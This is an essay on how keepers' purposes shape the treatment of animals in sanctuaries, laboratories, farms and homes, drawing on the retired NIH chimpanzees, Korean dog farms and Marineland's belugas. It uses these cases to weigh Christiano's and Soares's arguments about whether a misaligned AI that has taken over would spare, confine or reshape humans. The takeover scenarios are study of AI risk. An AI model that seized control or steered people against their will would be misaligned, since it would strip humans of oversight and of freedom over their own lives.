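On 18 November 2026 the NIH announced that its last chimpanzees, in Bastrop, Texas, would also go to Chimp Haven (Rise for Animals' *VICTORY*, 2026). American Anti-Vivisection Society's *Last of NIH chimps headed for sanctuary* (2026) gives their number as 33. The NIH had refused to move them because of their age and poor health, but a judge ruled the refusal unlawful, and they are due to travel in 2027, according to Species Unite's *The last government-owned chimpanzees in US laboratories*.

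The officials wanted to keep old chimpanzees where they were, and the campaigners wanted to move them. Both cited the animals' welfare, and both had a point. A long journey can kill a sick chimpanzee, while a healthier one might gain years in the woods, and nobody could ask the chimpanzees which risk they preferred.

Officials did consider the chimpanzees' friendships. Greenfieldboyce reports that some chimpanzees stayed in Texas because they had bonded with companions too frail to move. If they remained healthy, they could go to the sanctuary after their friend died. Michigan Public's *The NIH is 'largely finished' moving its former research chimps* (2022) describes Huey and Pancake, a pair in their mid-thirties who had been devoted to each other for more than two decades and moved together. A zoo's breeding coordinator might have separated them for genetic reasons.

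### Farm sanctuaries

The American movement to rescue farmed animals began in 1986 with Farm Sanctuary in Watkins Glen, New York. By 2015, the United States had at least fifty farmed animal sanctuaries open to visitors or volunteers, according to Donaldson and Kymlicka in *Farmed Animal Sanctuaries*. Farm vets have traditionally tried to keep young animals alive until slaughter, so sanctuaries have had to work out for themselves how to care for aging pigs and turkeys. In sanctuaries, chickens regrow lost feathers, and cows that arrive barely able to stand can learn to walk in hilly woods.

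Sanctuaries cannot undo selective breeding. A rescued hen still lays almost daily, which drains her calcium and makes her prone to cancer. Some sanctuaries feed her own eggs back to her, and some give her a hormone implant that stops her laying until it wears off. Commercial turkeys can have such thin skin that a male tears a female's back when he mounts her, so staff have to separate the sexes or watch them closely.

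Sanctuaries vary widely in how much space they give animals. The Pig Preserve in Tennessee keeps about a hundred pigs on a hundred acres, roughly 1,800 times the space per pig that California requires for a breeding sow. The pigs form their own groups and can avoid people. The Preserve has taken in "problem pigs" that fought with others elsewhere, and it reports that much of the aggression soon disappears. Nobody seems to have measured this, but the Preserve's account suggests that crowding caused some of the fights that other sanctuaries blamed on a pig's character.

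Most farm sanctuaries depend on donations, and many raise money by letting visitors meet the animals. They call the animals "ambassadors" for the billions still on farms, and hope that visitors will stop eating meat. So even these keepers often want something from their animals, and Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that this can affect which ones they rescue. A sanctuary may choose one of every common farm species, or the animals that industrial breeding has damaged most, to strengthen its case against farming.

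### The accreditation rules

Any place can call itself a sanctuary, and some petting zoos and hunting camps do. The Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries accredits those that give excellent care, don't exploit their animals, and have ethical policies on matters such as tours, trade and breeding, according to its *What is a Sanctuary*. Joining is voluntary. Accredited sanctuaries have to pass a peer review and a site visit every three years. The federation also checks whether they are financially stable, according to *The Sanctuary Earns GFAS Re-Accreditation* from The Elephant Sanctuary in Tennessee.

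The table gives the main rules from Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries' *General Animal Care Standards* (2022).

| Freedom | What the federation expects |
|---|---|
| Room to move and to leave | Space to move freely and fast, inside fences that prevent escape. Staff prune or remove trees that an animal could use to get out. |
| Chosen company | Staff put compatible animals together. They keep a social animal alone mainly for illness, quarantine or fighting. |
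| Mating and raising young | No intentional breeding of animals in lifetime care. A female that arrives pregnant keeps her young unless her life or theirs is in danger. |
| Control over one's own day | A choice of where to be, and access to as much of the enclosure as possible. |
| A full lifespan | Staff may kill an animal only as a last resort and in its own interest, never to make room for others. |

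The rule on killing has exceptions that are hard to reconcile with it. A sanctuary may kill an animal whose treatment would be an excessive financial burden, if no other place offers a reasonable alternative, and it may kill one that is likely to injure others. A cow with a curable illness could therefore be killed because the cure is too expensive, even though this would not be in her interest.

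Sanctuaries fence animals in partly because few of them have anywhere else to go. Many rescued wild animals grew up in captivity and could not survive on their own. Some sanctuaries do release animals where suitable habitat exists. One in the Republic of Congo released 37 orphaned chimpanzees into a national park between 1996 and 2001. Most survived, and several females later had young. But these orphans were born in the wild, unlike most American laboratory chimpanzees. The federation also permits breeding for release when a species is threatened and a suitable site exists.

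The usual reason sanctuaries prevent farm animals from breeding is limited space. The Open Sanctuary Project's *Why Residents Shouldn't Breed At A Farmed Animal Sanctuary* argues that every newborn takes a place that could have housed an animal with nowhere else to go. It also warns that pregnancy is risky, especially for females that farmers have bred many times. It advises sanctuaries to neuter male mammals, consider spaying females and collect birds' eggs every day.

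### Too many decisions made for the residents

Donaldson and Kymlicka admire the care that farm sanctuaries provide but think the staff decide too much for the animals. They compare sanctuaries with what the sociologist Erving Goffman called a total institution, such as an asylum or an orphanage, where people live cut off from society under a routine that others run. Research on shelters for homeless people and victims of domestic violence suggests that staff who think of themselves as carers can find it harder to notice when they are violating residents' rights. They adopt rules partly for their own convenience, and the residents have little power to object.

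A sanctuary pig may choose where to sleep and which pig to lie next to. Donaldson and Kymlicka call this micro-agency and value it. But the pig has little macro-agency, the ability to choose between different ways of living, such as in a mixed herd or mostly in the woods. Staff usually separate species for safety and because they assume that pigs want to be with pigs. Where sanctuaries let species mix, many animals make friends with members of other species.

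The two authors object most strongly to the near-universal ban on breeding. They argue that nobody would accept sterilising people in a refugee camp to make room for more refugees, even though the camp may be just as short of space. They agree that unlimited births would ruin a sanctuary, and that pregnancy would be dangerous for many animals that farmers have bred for high yields. But a sanctuary could allow some births and let animals without young help raise those of other animals.

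One turkey at a private sanctuary near Kingston, Ontario, seems to have got around the ban. Staff were removing the turkeys' eggs, but she could fly over the fence, so she nested outside. She came back with a chick and later left with it to join a wild flock. Unlike the caged hen that Brambell described, she evidently still felt the urge to brood, but her hardy breed was much closer to wild turkeys than commercial hens are to junglefowl.

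As an alternative, Donaldson and Kymlicka propose running sanctuaries as communities that animals help to shape. Their model is Botton Village in Yorkshire, where about 150 of the 280 residents had intellectual disabilities. The others lived with them as neighbours, hosts and fellow workers rather than paid carers, and everyone could influence decisions. A sanctuary could appoint someone to argue for the animals whenever staff cite safety or efficiency as a reason to restrict them. It could also give animals more varied land and see what they do with it, accepting that some will get hurt.

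VINE, a sanctuary in Vermont, already does some of this. *Animal Agency in Community*, by Blattner, Donaldson and Wilcox, describes more than 600 animals of about 18 species living there on a hundred acres, with no programme for visitors. Many of the animals mix freely, and one group of cows lives mostly apart from people. Staff make important decisions in a barn among the animals, which is a useful reminder of whom the decisions affect, but the animals have no vote.

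Even VINE sterilises animals and has fences. Its co-founder Miriam Jones admits that the animals' life there is not "a free state of being". Blattner and colleagues attribute these restrictions mostly to conditions outside the sanctuary. If nobody farmed animals, those at VINE might be freer to have young, and if neighbours welcomed a wandering cow instead of impounding or killing her, the boundaries could be looser.

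The Open Sanctuary Project defends the usual rules without addressing Donaldson and Kymlicka directly. It says that hens allowed to roam a whole property sometimes disappear and come back with chicks, and that predators kill others while they sit on their eggs. Many of the chicks will be cockerels, which are already hard to find homes for. It therefore recommends keeping birds in a secure yard. It also argues that breeding residents is exploitation, because it doesn't benefit them and encourages people to think that animals exist for human enjoyment.

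The argument about room is much better than the one about exploitation. Breeding lambs to attract visitors would exploit the sheep, but letting two sheep mate because they want to would not. The room argument is hard to dismiss while farms kill billions of animals a year. Yet it would apply equally to a refugee camp, where people reject it because they think humans have a right to have children. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether animals have a similar right, or only an interest that staff may weigh against another animal's life.

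Sanctuaries have moved a little towards their critics' views. In 2024 The Open Sanctuary Project released a podcast episode on how to give residents more agency. The critics Donaldson and Kymlicka, in turn, accept limits on animals' freedom to leave. They write in *Political Animals* that most domesticated animals are unlikely to be able to leave human society safely in the short term, because little unsettled land remains and the animals have lost the traditions they would need to survive there.

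### Whether an AI would be kind

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a misaligned AI might well care a little about what people want, and not just about having them around. He is not especially optimistic, since he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. But he considers it unreasonable to be sure that everyone would die. His argument runs roughly as follows:

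1. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want. They would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on it.
2. Humans are the only minds of this kind that anyone has observed, so the one known case is a kind one.
3. A mind with many different preferences has many chances to include some kindness, and neither evolution nor training would do much to remove an amount too small to matter.
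4. It is therefore plausible that an AI would devote at least a trillionth of its resources to what people want.
5. An AI that controlled a vast amount of matter and energy could do a lot for people with that share, provided it had no stronger reason to harm them.

Christiano adds that developers train AIs to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind, which might produce some real kindness. He takes seriously the counterargument that developers might eventually train this kindness away if it were a handicap in training. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable.

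Nate Soares agrees that a trillionth of an AI's resources would give people a decent chance of an enjoyable future if the AI spent it in precisely the right way. He doubts that it would, because there are many ways to "satisfy preferences" and most of them go badly. An AI might grant people's wishes exactly as stated, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

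Soares also questions whether humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend five dollars to give all the world's fish what they want, but he would rather spend it on helping them become creatures that understand friendship. He thinks most people who set out to help a weaker species would steer it in a similar way. An AI might steer humans too, toward stranger ideals.

Christiano replies that ordinary people stop helping creatures that object. If people offered help that another species considered as bad as death, they would notice and try something else. He thinks only a few people, such as some utilitarians, would continue because they had calculated that the result was better.

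Soares was worried about something harder to notice, that people might agree to every step and still end up as something they would have refused to become at the start. The exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them, though he wasn't sure how likely.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about AI and rationality, doubts that this kind of concern would survive much reflection. A very powerful mind could create any number of new beings, and might see no reason to favour those that already exist. It might also decide that it should direct its kindness towards an improved human, and that present-day humans hardly qualify. He expects his own idea of kindness might change in this way if he thought about it long enough. Christiano doubts that people in general would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures,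 however long they reflected.

### What sanctuaries add to the debate

Sanctuaries support Christiano's first step, because people spend money on them to give animals what they want and get little back. But sanctuaries help few animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka put the number in North American farm sanctuaries in the thousands, while farms in the United States and Canada kill more than nine billion land animals a year. That is roughly one rescued animal for every million killed. Christiano's argument is consistent with this, because people kill farm animals for something they value. An AI would have far less to gain by killing people, because sparing them would take so little of its resources.

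The evidence on steering favours Soares. Sanctuary staff are about as well-meaning as keepers get, yet they still choose most animals' companions, decide whether they may have young, and neuter them. Neutering also changes what an animal wants. Donaldson and Kymlicka mention evidence that neutered rabbits live together more peacefully and have time for things other than mating and fighting, so the change may be good for them. But the steering has been mild, since sanctuaries aren't trying to turn animals into better creatures.

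Whether sanctuary staff stop when an animal objects seems to depend on what it objects to. Staff will readily change a goat's food or move it away from a bully, but when a hen hides her eggs in the bushes, the recommended response is a more secure yard. Staff have reasons for overruling her that they could never explain to her. People could explain their objections to an AI in detail, so Christiano's reply is stronger for humans than for animals. But the AI would still have to take those objections seriously, and it might regard them much as a vet regards a cow's struggling against an injection.

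Sanctuaries also bear on a small part of Habryka's argument. Donaldson and Kymlicka report that some animal advocates, including many who run sanctuaries, have concluded that domesticated animals should die out. After thinking hard about what kindness to farm animals requires, these advocates decided to care for every existing animal and prevent the next generation. This only partly supports Habryka, because their reflection on kindness led them to oppose the existence of future animals without endangering the existing ones.

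We can't learn from sanctuaries whether an AI would have any kindness at all, because their staff are human and have human instincts towards suffering animals. None of them has reflected for as long as a superintelligent AI could, or had the power to replace their animals with better ones.

### Which freedoms sanctuaries take away

Sanctuaries consistently deny animals the freedom to leave and the freedom to mate and raise young. Many also routinely neuter male mammals, so those animals lose an intact body too. How much animals can choose their company and control their day varies between sanctuaries, as VINE and the Pig Preserve show. Animals are more secure than on a farm, but they still depend on donors or a government budget. Sanctuaries do best at providing care and a full lifespan.

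Sanctuaries confine animals mostly because there is little safe land to release them into. When there is some, a sanctuary may let animals go, as happened with the chimpanzees in Congo. Staff also judge how much risk to accept, and they could give many animals more freedom if they accepted more injuries.

The reason for the ban on breeding is less obvious, because sanctuaries have both practical and moral grounds for it. Farm sanctuaries are short of room, but the argument about exploitation would apply even if they had plenty. Chimpanzees are a better test, because few American research chimpanzees still need a home. Sanctuaries still have practical reasons not to breed them, since caring for a newborn for fifty years would be expensive and some former pets and laboratory animals need places. But even a rich sanctuary would probably refuse, because its staff think nobody should breed chimpanzees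 for a life in captivity. That is a reasonable judgement about what is good for chimpanzees.

A kind AI with a large share of the sun's energy would have plenty of room for people. It could still decide, for similar reasons, that no more humans should be born into its care.

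## How treatment changes when the purpose changes or ends

Laboratories mostly keep mice and fish, farms mostly keep chickens, and households mostly keep dogs and cats. Species usually changes along with purpose, so people might treat a hen worse than a spaniel because of her species rather than the purpose they keep her for. We can separate the two explanations by comparing animals of one species that people keep for different purposes, or by looking at what happens to animals when their keepers no longer have a purpose for them.

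### Rabbits, pigs and dogs

People keep rabbits, pigs and dogs in laboratories, on farms and at home. Europeans farm rabbits and pigs but not dogs, so the row for dogs as food describes South Korea, where farmers recently kept hundreds of thousands of them. The laboratory minimums come from the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), and the minimum for farmed pigs from an EU directive of 2008.

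| Animal | Kept for | Minimum space | Company | Procedures | Usual age at death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Research | 1,200 cm² each at 7–10 weeks; 4,200 cm² for one or two adults of 3–5 kg | Compatible groups, with exceptions | Whatever an approved project allows | Depends on the study |
| Rabbit | Food | No EU figure; commonly 450–600 cm² | Young in groups, most breeding females alone | Rarely any surgery | 10–13 weeks |
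| Rabbit | Company | No EU figure; a British charity advises 6 m² for a pair | No EU rule | Neutering | About 4 years in Britain |
| Pig | Research | 1 m² at 100 kg | Compatible groups, with exceptions | Whatever an approved project allows | Depends on the study |
| Pig | Food | 0.65 m² at 100 kg | Groups, except sows around birth and mating | Castration; tail docking, though not as a routine | About 6 months |
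| Pig | Company | No EU figure | No EU rule | Neutering | Often over 10 years |
| Dog | Research | 4 m² for one or two dogs up to 20 kg | At most 4 hours alone at a time | Whatever an approved project allows | 7–12 months in a standard 90-day safety test |
| Dog | Food (South Korea) | None | No rule | No rules on humane slaughter | About a year |
| Dog | Company | No EU figure for private owners | No EU rule for private owners | Neutering, in most countries | About 12.5 years in Britain |

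Laboratory animals are entitled to more room than farmed ones. A shed that holds 1,000 pigs weighing 100 kilograms each under the farm rules could hold only 650 under the research rules. A rabbit in its ninth week has at least twice as much floor space in a laboratory as on a typical farm.

EU law sets no minimum cage size for farmed rabbits. A general 1998 directive forbids farmers to restrict an animal's movement in a way that causes unnecessary suffering or injury, and leaves any measurements to national governments. Germany has set some, but many countries have not.

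The law specifies even fewer measurements for pets. England's Animal Welfare Act does not say how big a pet's home must be. Germany does set minimums for kennelled dogs, starting at 6 square metres for a dog up to 50 centimetres tall at the shoulder. By comparison, two laboratory beagles may share 4 square metres.

European law explicitly sorts animals by purpose. The 2008 directive defines a pig as one kept for breeding or fattening, so it doesn't cover a family's pet pig. The 1998 directive excludes laboratory animals, and the research directive excludes ordinary farming. A laboratory may keep its rabbits and pigs by farm standards if it is studying agriculture and needs commercial conditions to do so. A pig's minimum space can then fall by about a third, even in the same building, because the purpose of the research has changed.

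Research animals also have better protection against pain. EU law lets a farmer castrate a piglet in its first week without an anaesthetic, although Germany and some other countries have forbidden this. A scientist who castrated a piglet in an experiment would normally have to use an anaesthetic. Each year, governments must inspect at least a third of the establishments that use research animals. The farm directives set no such quota, and inspectors rarely enter a pet owner's home unless somebody complains.

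A research pig may have more room than a farmed pig and an attentive vet, but a scientist may then block one of its arteries to imitate a heart attack. Better housing and care therefore don't make a laboratory a better place for a pig than a farm. Generous housing is also easier to require when few animals get it. European laboratories use tens of thousands of pigs a year, while European farms send more than 200 million to slaughter, and pens are a small part of the cost of a medical study.

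Species still matters a lot within one purpose. Two 15-kilogram dogs in a European laboratory must get at least 2 square metres each, while pigs of the same weight must get at least 0.35 square metres each, in a pen of at least 2 square metres. That difference of nearly six to one is much larger than the difference between a laboratory pig and a farmed one. Laboratories must also keep an individual history for every dog, but not for a pig or a rabbit, and the history goes with the dog if somebody adopts it. The directive requires countries that allow rehoming to make laboratories prepare the animals for it, but dogs find homes much more easily than pigs do.

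Some of the difference may reflect what dogs and pigs need, but little evidence suggests that a pig needs only a sixth as much space as a dog. A more likely reason is that the voters and officials who set the rules have dogs at home. If so, a laboratory dog benefits because people keep other dogs as pets.

The clearest effect of purpose is on how long an animal lives. Rabbits, pigs and dogs raised for food die within about a year, while those kept as pets can live for many years. A well-kept rabbit can live to eight or more, but the median in British vets' records for pet rabbits is about four.

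Keepers also use different breeds for different purposes, which makes the comparison an imperfect test. Laboratory dogs are mostly beagles, and Korean farmers mostly raised large yellow dogs that few city families would choose. Still, breed can hardly explain why a pig dies at six months on a farm but at twelve years as a pet.

### Whether using an animal changes how people see it

A farmer may give a pig little room because room is expensive. Raising pigs for meat may also have led him to believe that they don't mind. If so, the purpose influences treatment both through money and through the keeper's idea of what the animal feels.

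*The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing* (Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian, 2011) tested the second effect with tree kangaroos, which participants were unlikely to have opinions about. Participants read about a tree kangaroo in a distant country. The texts differed in whether they presented the animal as food, whether it had been killed, and whether humans were responsible for its death. Participants then judged how much the animal could suffer and how much moral concern it deserved.

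People who read that the tree kangaroo was food thought it less able to suffer, and this lower estimate went with less moral concern. Reading that the animal was killed, or that humans were responsible, made no such difference. If participants had just been excusing a death, the texts about killing should have had a similar effect. Participants' earlier opinions of tree kangaroos can't easily explain the result either, because the researchers decided which text each person read.

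The experiment is good evidence that calling an animal food can lower people's estimate of its mind. It is weaker evidence about how large or lasting the change is, because it was short and participants were judging an animal they would never meet. It also measured only opinions, and someone who rates a tree kangaroo's mind slightly lower may not treat the animal any worse.

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave participants dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked them about animals. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef only indirectly affected how much of a mind they thought the cow had. A single snack therefore seems to have shifted people's views a little, although they had presumably eaten beef many times before.

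Later work suggests that people also discount inconvenient facts. In a 2016 study by Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan, participants thought intelligence should count in favour of a tapir or an imaginary alien species, but gave it much less weight when the animal was a pig.

The rival explanation is that people choose which species to eat by how they already see them. A 2012 study by Matthew Ruby and Steven Heine supports this, finding that people in several countries were more disgusted by the idea of eating animals they considered intelligent or emotional. But people didn't choose at random which species to farm and which to keep as pets, so a present-day survey can't show whether they had a low opinion of pigs before they started eating them.

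*Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, by Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues, compared how vegetarians and vegans and people who eat meat view many kinds of animal, including kinds people don't eat. The vegetarians and vegans credited most kinds with greater mental capacities. This result is equally consistent with eating meat lowering people's opinion of animals and with people who have a high opinion of animals giving up meat. Both groups also rated some kinds of animal below others. Vegetarians have no meat-eating to justify, so at least part of the ranking must have another cause, such as how closely an animal resembles a human.

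Both explanations are probably right. People may first pick animals that seem dull or distant, or that are easy to raise, and then think less of them because they eat them. The Bratanova experiment supports the second step but doesn't settle the first. It also gives a reason to doubt keepers' sincere reports that their animals don't suffer much, since keepers may believe this partly because they use the animals.

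### American horses after the motor vehicle

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920. The animals pulled ploughs, wagons and reapers, and millions more worked in towns. Then tractors, lorries and cars took over the work, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

Most of that fall came from fewer births, because farmers with a new tractor stopped breeding replacements. Forty years is longer than nearly any horse lives, so almost every horse alive in 1920 would have been dead by 1960 even if its owner had kept it for its whole life.

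Many owners also sold their horses for slaughter. From the early 1920s, a company in Rockford, Illinois, canned the meat of horses no longer needed for work as Ken-L Ration, one of the first popular dog foods. Nobody compensated owners for the value their working horses had lost, and selling a horse for slaughter was often the last income they could get from it.

The number of horses later recovered because people who didn't need horses for work wanted to ride them. The American Horse Council, a trade association, estimated 9.2 million horses in 2005 and about 6.7 million in 2023. Counting methods have changed too much for an exact comparison with 1960, but the number has risen since then. Most horses today are used for riding, showing or racing.

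The recovery in horse numbers did little for the kinds of horse that had done most of the work, because the market for leisure horses favoured lighter and quicker breeds. Percherons, heavy horses bred for pulling, had been the most numerous draught breed in the United States, but in 1954 breeders there registered only 85 new ones.

A leisure horse may also be sent to slaughter if its owner loses interest or runs out of money. The last American plants that slaughtered horses for human consumption closed in 2007, but dealers kept exporting live horses to Mexican and Canadian slaughterhouses. They sent more than 150,000 in 2012 and around 20,000 a year by 2023.

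Wild horses in the American West show how much public affection can do for animals. By 1971, hunters had reduced them to perhaps 20,000, partly to supply the pet food trade. Congress protected them that year after a campaign in which thousands of schoolchildren wrote letters. About 70,000 now live on public land. The government considers that too many, so it rounds some up and keeps around 60,000 in corrals and pastures, at a cost of over $100 million a year. It keeps paying for them, though they do no work and hardly anyone rides them, largely because voters would be outraged if officials shot them.

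### South Korea's farmed dogs

In January 2024 South Korea passed a law against breeding, slaughtering and selling dogs for food. The ban takes full effect on 7 February 2027, and offenders will then risk up to three years in prison. Dog meat had been losing popularity for years as younger Koreans came to see dogs as pets.

Dog meat farmers left the business faster than the government expected. Ko (2026) reports in *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban* that they had 468,000 caged dogs in August 2024 and about 7,600 in September 2026. Of 1,537 registered farms, 198 were still open. Farms face immediate closure if they increase their stock or fail to keep males and females apart.

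Very few of the dogs seem to have found homes. According to The Straits Times' *Where are they?* (2026), data obtained by a lawmaker show 623 adoptions by February 2026 and just under 500 dogs sent to shelters. Together, that is about one in 400 of the dogs on the farms in August 2024. Animal welfare groups and former farmers think most of the others died. Ju Yeong-bong, a former dog farmer and Christian pastor, acknowledged that people had probably "already eaten" them.

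The state paid farmers up to 600,000 won, roughly US$400, for each dog they got rid of, but the rules did not require anyone to save the dogs. An inspector told the reporters that officials check that a farm has no dogs left before it gets the money, but are not involved in where the dogs go. A farmer could therefore collect the payment and still sell the dog for meat. Paying the top rate for all 468,000 dogs would have cost the government about 281 billion won.

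The ban did not cause most of these deaths. Farmers usually slaughtered dogs at about a year old, so nearly all of those alive in August 2024 would have been dead two years later even without the ban. The law's main benefit is that farmers did not breed another few hundred thousand dogs to replace them. It also gave people an unusually good chance to save the existing dogs, because keepers were being paid to give them up, but hardly anyone did so.

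Koreans' affection for dogs rarely led them to adopt farmed ones. Families in flats want small breeds, and many farmed dogs were large. CARE, an animal rights group, says it has rehomed about 2,500 farmed dogs in more than two decades, nearly all of them abroad and about two dozen in South Korea. Humane World for Animals' *Historic* describes the charity's last large-scale rescue from a Korean dog meat farm, which took in just over 70 dogs.

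American beagles fared much better when their breeder closed. In 2022 the owner of a Virginia site that bred them for laboratories agreed to give up nearly 4,000 dogs after inspectors found serious violations. Within about two months a charity had moved them all to shelters and rescue groups across the country, and families queued to adopt them. These dogs were easier to find homes for than the nearly half a million large dogs in South Korea because beagles are friendly and fairly small, the case was famous, and 4,000 is a small number for a country as large as the United States.

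The 7,600 dogs that remained in September may have better prospects, since it will soon be illegal to slaughter them for food. Ko writes that the agriculture ministry expects about that many to need care and has asked local governments to plan for them based on each dog's breed, size, age and sociability, which are roughly the qualities an adopter would ask about.

### The belugas at Marineland

Marineland, an amusement park on the Canadian side of Niagara Falls, had one of the world's largest collections of captive whales. *Six Beluga Whales Escape Theme Park That Threatened Euthanization* (Gegan, 2026) attributes its closure in 2024 to poor sales, bad publicity and a federal law against keeping and breeding whales and dolphins in captivity. Twenty whales had reportedly died there since 2019. When the park closed, it still had 30 belugas and four dolphins to feed, but no income from visitors.

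In 2025 Marineland tried to send the belugas to Chimelong Ocean Kingdom, an aquarium in China. Canada's fisheries minister, Joanne Thompson, refused permission. FOX 4's *Six beluga whales from Marineland in Canada arrive in the US* reports that she called the refusal consistent with the 2019 law, which made it illegal to use whales in entertainment shows. The park then said it was running out of money and might have to kill the animals.

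Releasing the belugas was hardly realistic, because they would have struggled to find food. The Prindle Institute, which studies ethics, says that North America has no sea sanctuary for belugas and that Iceland's could not take all 30. A new Canadian sanctuary would have taken a long time to build, and caring for the whales there would have cost about $2 million a year, or some $67,000 per whale. Some research also suggests that captive whales find the open sea stressful.

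Marineland and the Canadian government agreed on another plan in June 2026. According to Species Unite's *28 beluga whales are to be moved from a shuttered theme park*, ten belugas went to Shedd Aquarium in Chicago, thirteen to SeaWorld San Antonio, three to SeaWorld San Diego and two to Georgia Aquarium. The other two belugas and the four dolphins went to Oceanogràfic València in Spain. The animals travelled in six transports over six weeks, in groups that took account of which ones had bonded.

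Six of the 30 belugas had died by 18 October 2026. blooloop's *Five of 30 beluga whales rescued from Marineland have died* (2026) lists four deaths at Shedd and one in Valencia. CP24's *Beluga rescued from closed Ontario park dies in California* (2026) reports the sixth, a nine-year-old male named Cyprus at SeaWorld San Diego. He had seemed to be doing well for eight weeks, but he stopped eating on a Friday and had died by that Sunday. One of the four dolphins has also died.

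Six deaths in about three months is a far higher rate than Marineland's roughly three a year. But some of the whales were already ill. Shedd found long-standing intestinal disease in two, and a preliminary examination of a third found chronic liver disease. The journey may have hastened the whales' deaths, as moves between zoos seem to have done for Asian elephants, but nobody knows how long they would have lived at a bankrupt park. Shedd says its other six are eating well.

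Atlanta News First reported in June that the Canadian government had not decided whether to help pay for the move. The aquariums now have to feed the whales and give them veterinary care, possibly for decades, but they can expect the belugas to attract visitors. So most of the whales survived because other keepers had the same use for them that Marineland once had.

### Animals that stop being useful

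The table compares the three cases. The horses' figures describe a changing population over several human generations, while the belugas' describe 30 particular animals.

| | American horses and mules | South Korea's farmed dogs | Marineland's belugas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | About 26 million (around 1920) | 468,000 (August 2024) | 30 (early 2026) |
| After | About 3 million (1960) | About 7,600 (September 2026) | 24 (October 2026) |
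| What happened to most | Owners did not replace them, and sold many for slaughter | Farmers probably slaughtered them | Other aquariums took them |
| Rehomed | Few, until riding became popular | About 1,100 by February 2026, including those in shelters | All 30, of which six then died |
| Who paid | Owners | The state, for each dog removed | The new keepers, for upkeep |

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) responds to people who hope that an AI with no interest in their welfare would leave them alone. An imagined objector points out that humans have not killed all the cows. Soares answers that the horse population fell dramatically after the car was invented. He thinks the number of cows might collapse too if meat grown from cells replaces them.

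The objector replies that there are still plenty of horses, because people like them. Soares agrees that the horses that outlasted their economic usefulness are alive because some people enjoy having them around, and he thinks people would be safe with an AI that felt the same about people. But the AI would have to enjoy human company more than the company of anything else it could make from the same material. Soares thinks getting an AI to care in that way is a large problem that nobody knows how to solve.

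Soares's account of horses is broadly right. Their numbers fell when the work ended and rose when people wanted them for pleasure. But wild horses survived in the West for decades while most ranchers regarded them as pests. They lived on poor, remote land, and killing the last of them was more trouble than it was worth. Neglected animals can survive for a while if their keepers have no use for the place where they live. Soares expects an AI to have a use for everywhere, including the sun, so in his view this exception would not help people much.

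The Korean dogs show that liking a kind of animal is not enough to save the ones already in captivity. South Korea banned the dog meat trade largely because its people had grown fond of dogs. That fondness prevented another generation of farm dogs, but it did almost nothing for those still in cages, which had nowhere to go. To survive, a farmed dog needed a particular person who wanted it, or at least a government that would pay for its keep.

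Marineland's belugas fit Soares's claim better, though their fate didn't depend only on people who enjoyed having belugas around. Chimelong wanted the whales too, but the Canadian government stopped the sale. Public anger also made it hard for the park to carry out its threat to kill them. It also helped that a handful of aquariums had room for thirty named whales, whereas South Korea would have needed places for more than 15,000 times as many dogs.

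Paul Christiano objected in the comments that Soares had skipped the main question of whether an AI would care even slightly about people, given how little it would take to spare them. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would gladly spend much more on preserving the environment, helping aliens or even treating fictional characters well.

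The three cases can't refute Christiano, because keeping these animals was never trivial. A horse eats several tonnes of hay a year, and a large dog may need food, walks and a vet for a decade. Owners who were mildly fond of an old plough horse might have sold it even though they would have kept it if its upkeep had been a few cents a year. Soares's claim about horses is about affection strong enough that owners will pay for substantial upkeep, while Christiano's is about cases where upkeep costs almost nothing.

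Soares replied that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he still expected it to build an improved imitation, which he did not count as letting people live. The history of the Percheron, a draft horse, gives his reply some support. Americans still liked horses after the tractor arrived, but once they were choosing them for pleasure rather than work, they mostly chose other breeds.

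## Whether the comparison carries over from animals to humans

The way humans treat animals is a guide to how an AI would treat humans only if four things are true:

1. A keeper's motive shapes which freedoms the kept beings lose.
2. A misaligned AI that kept humans would have a motive resembling one of the human ones.
3. The same motive would take away the same freedoms if the keeper were far richer and more capable than any human.
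4. Losing those freedoms would harm humans at least as much as it harms animals.

If all four hold, someone who knew why an AI was keeping people could roughly predict what those people would lose, and could expect the loss to be serious.

The link between motive and treatment has the best support. Farmed pigs, for instance, die at about six months, while pet pigs often live past ten years. But motive does not predict every loss. Norwegians and Americans disagree about neutering dogs, though both keep them for company, and many laboratories leave cages bare although nests would not spoil the experiments. Such losses depend on custom, money or inattention.

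### Whether an AI's motives would resemble human ones

Humans are the keepers in laboratories, farms, homes, zoos and sanctuaries, so these settings are not five separate sources of evidence. The keepers share instincts, such as a fondness for large eyes and round heads. If farmers in rich and poor countries treat calves alike, local custom can't explain it, but something peculiar to humans still could.

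A few other species also keep animals. Some ants tend aphids, small sap-sucking insects, for the sugary liquid they excrete. The ants drive off ladybirds, but they may also bite off the aphids' wings, and eat some of the aphids when they have plenty. In 2007 Tom Oliver and colleagues found that chemicals the ants leave behind make aphids walk more slowly, which probably keeps them near the nest. Ants have no concept of prices, but they protect, confine and kill aphids much as farmers do livestock. This is modest evidence that wanting a yield has similar effects in very different keepers, although evolution produced both ants and farmers.

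AIs do not evolve that way, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to have strange desires. Training rewards behaviour, and many different desires can lead to the same behaviour. Evolution, for example, favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but it left their descendants with a taste for sweetness that calorie-free sweeteners also satisfy. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might end up wanting something that only happened to accompany helpfulness, such as messages of thanks.

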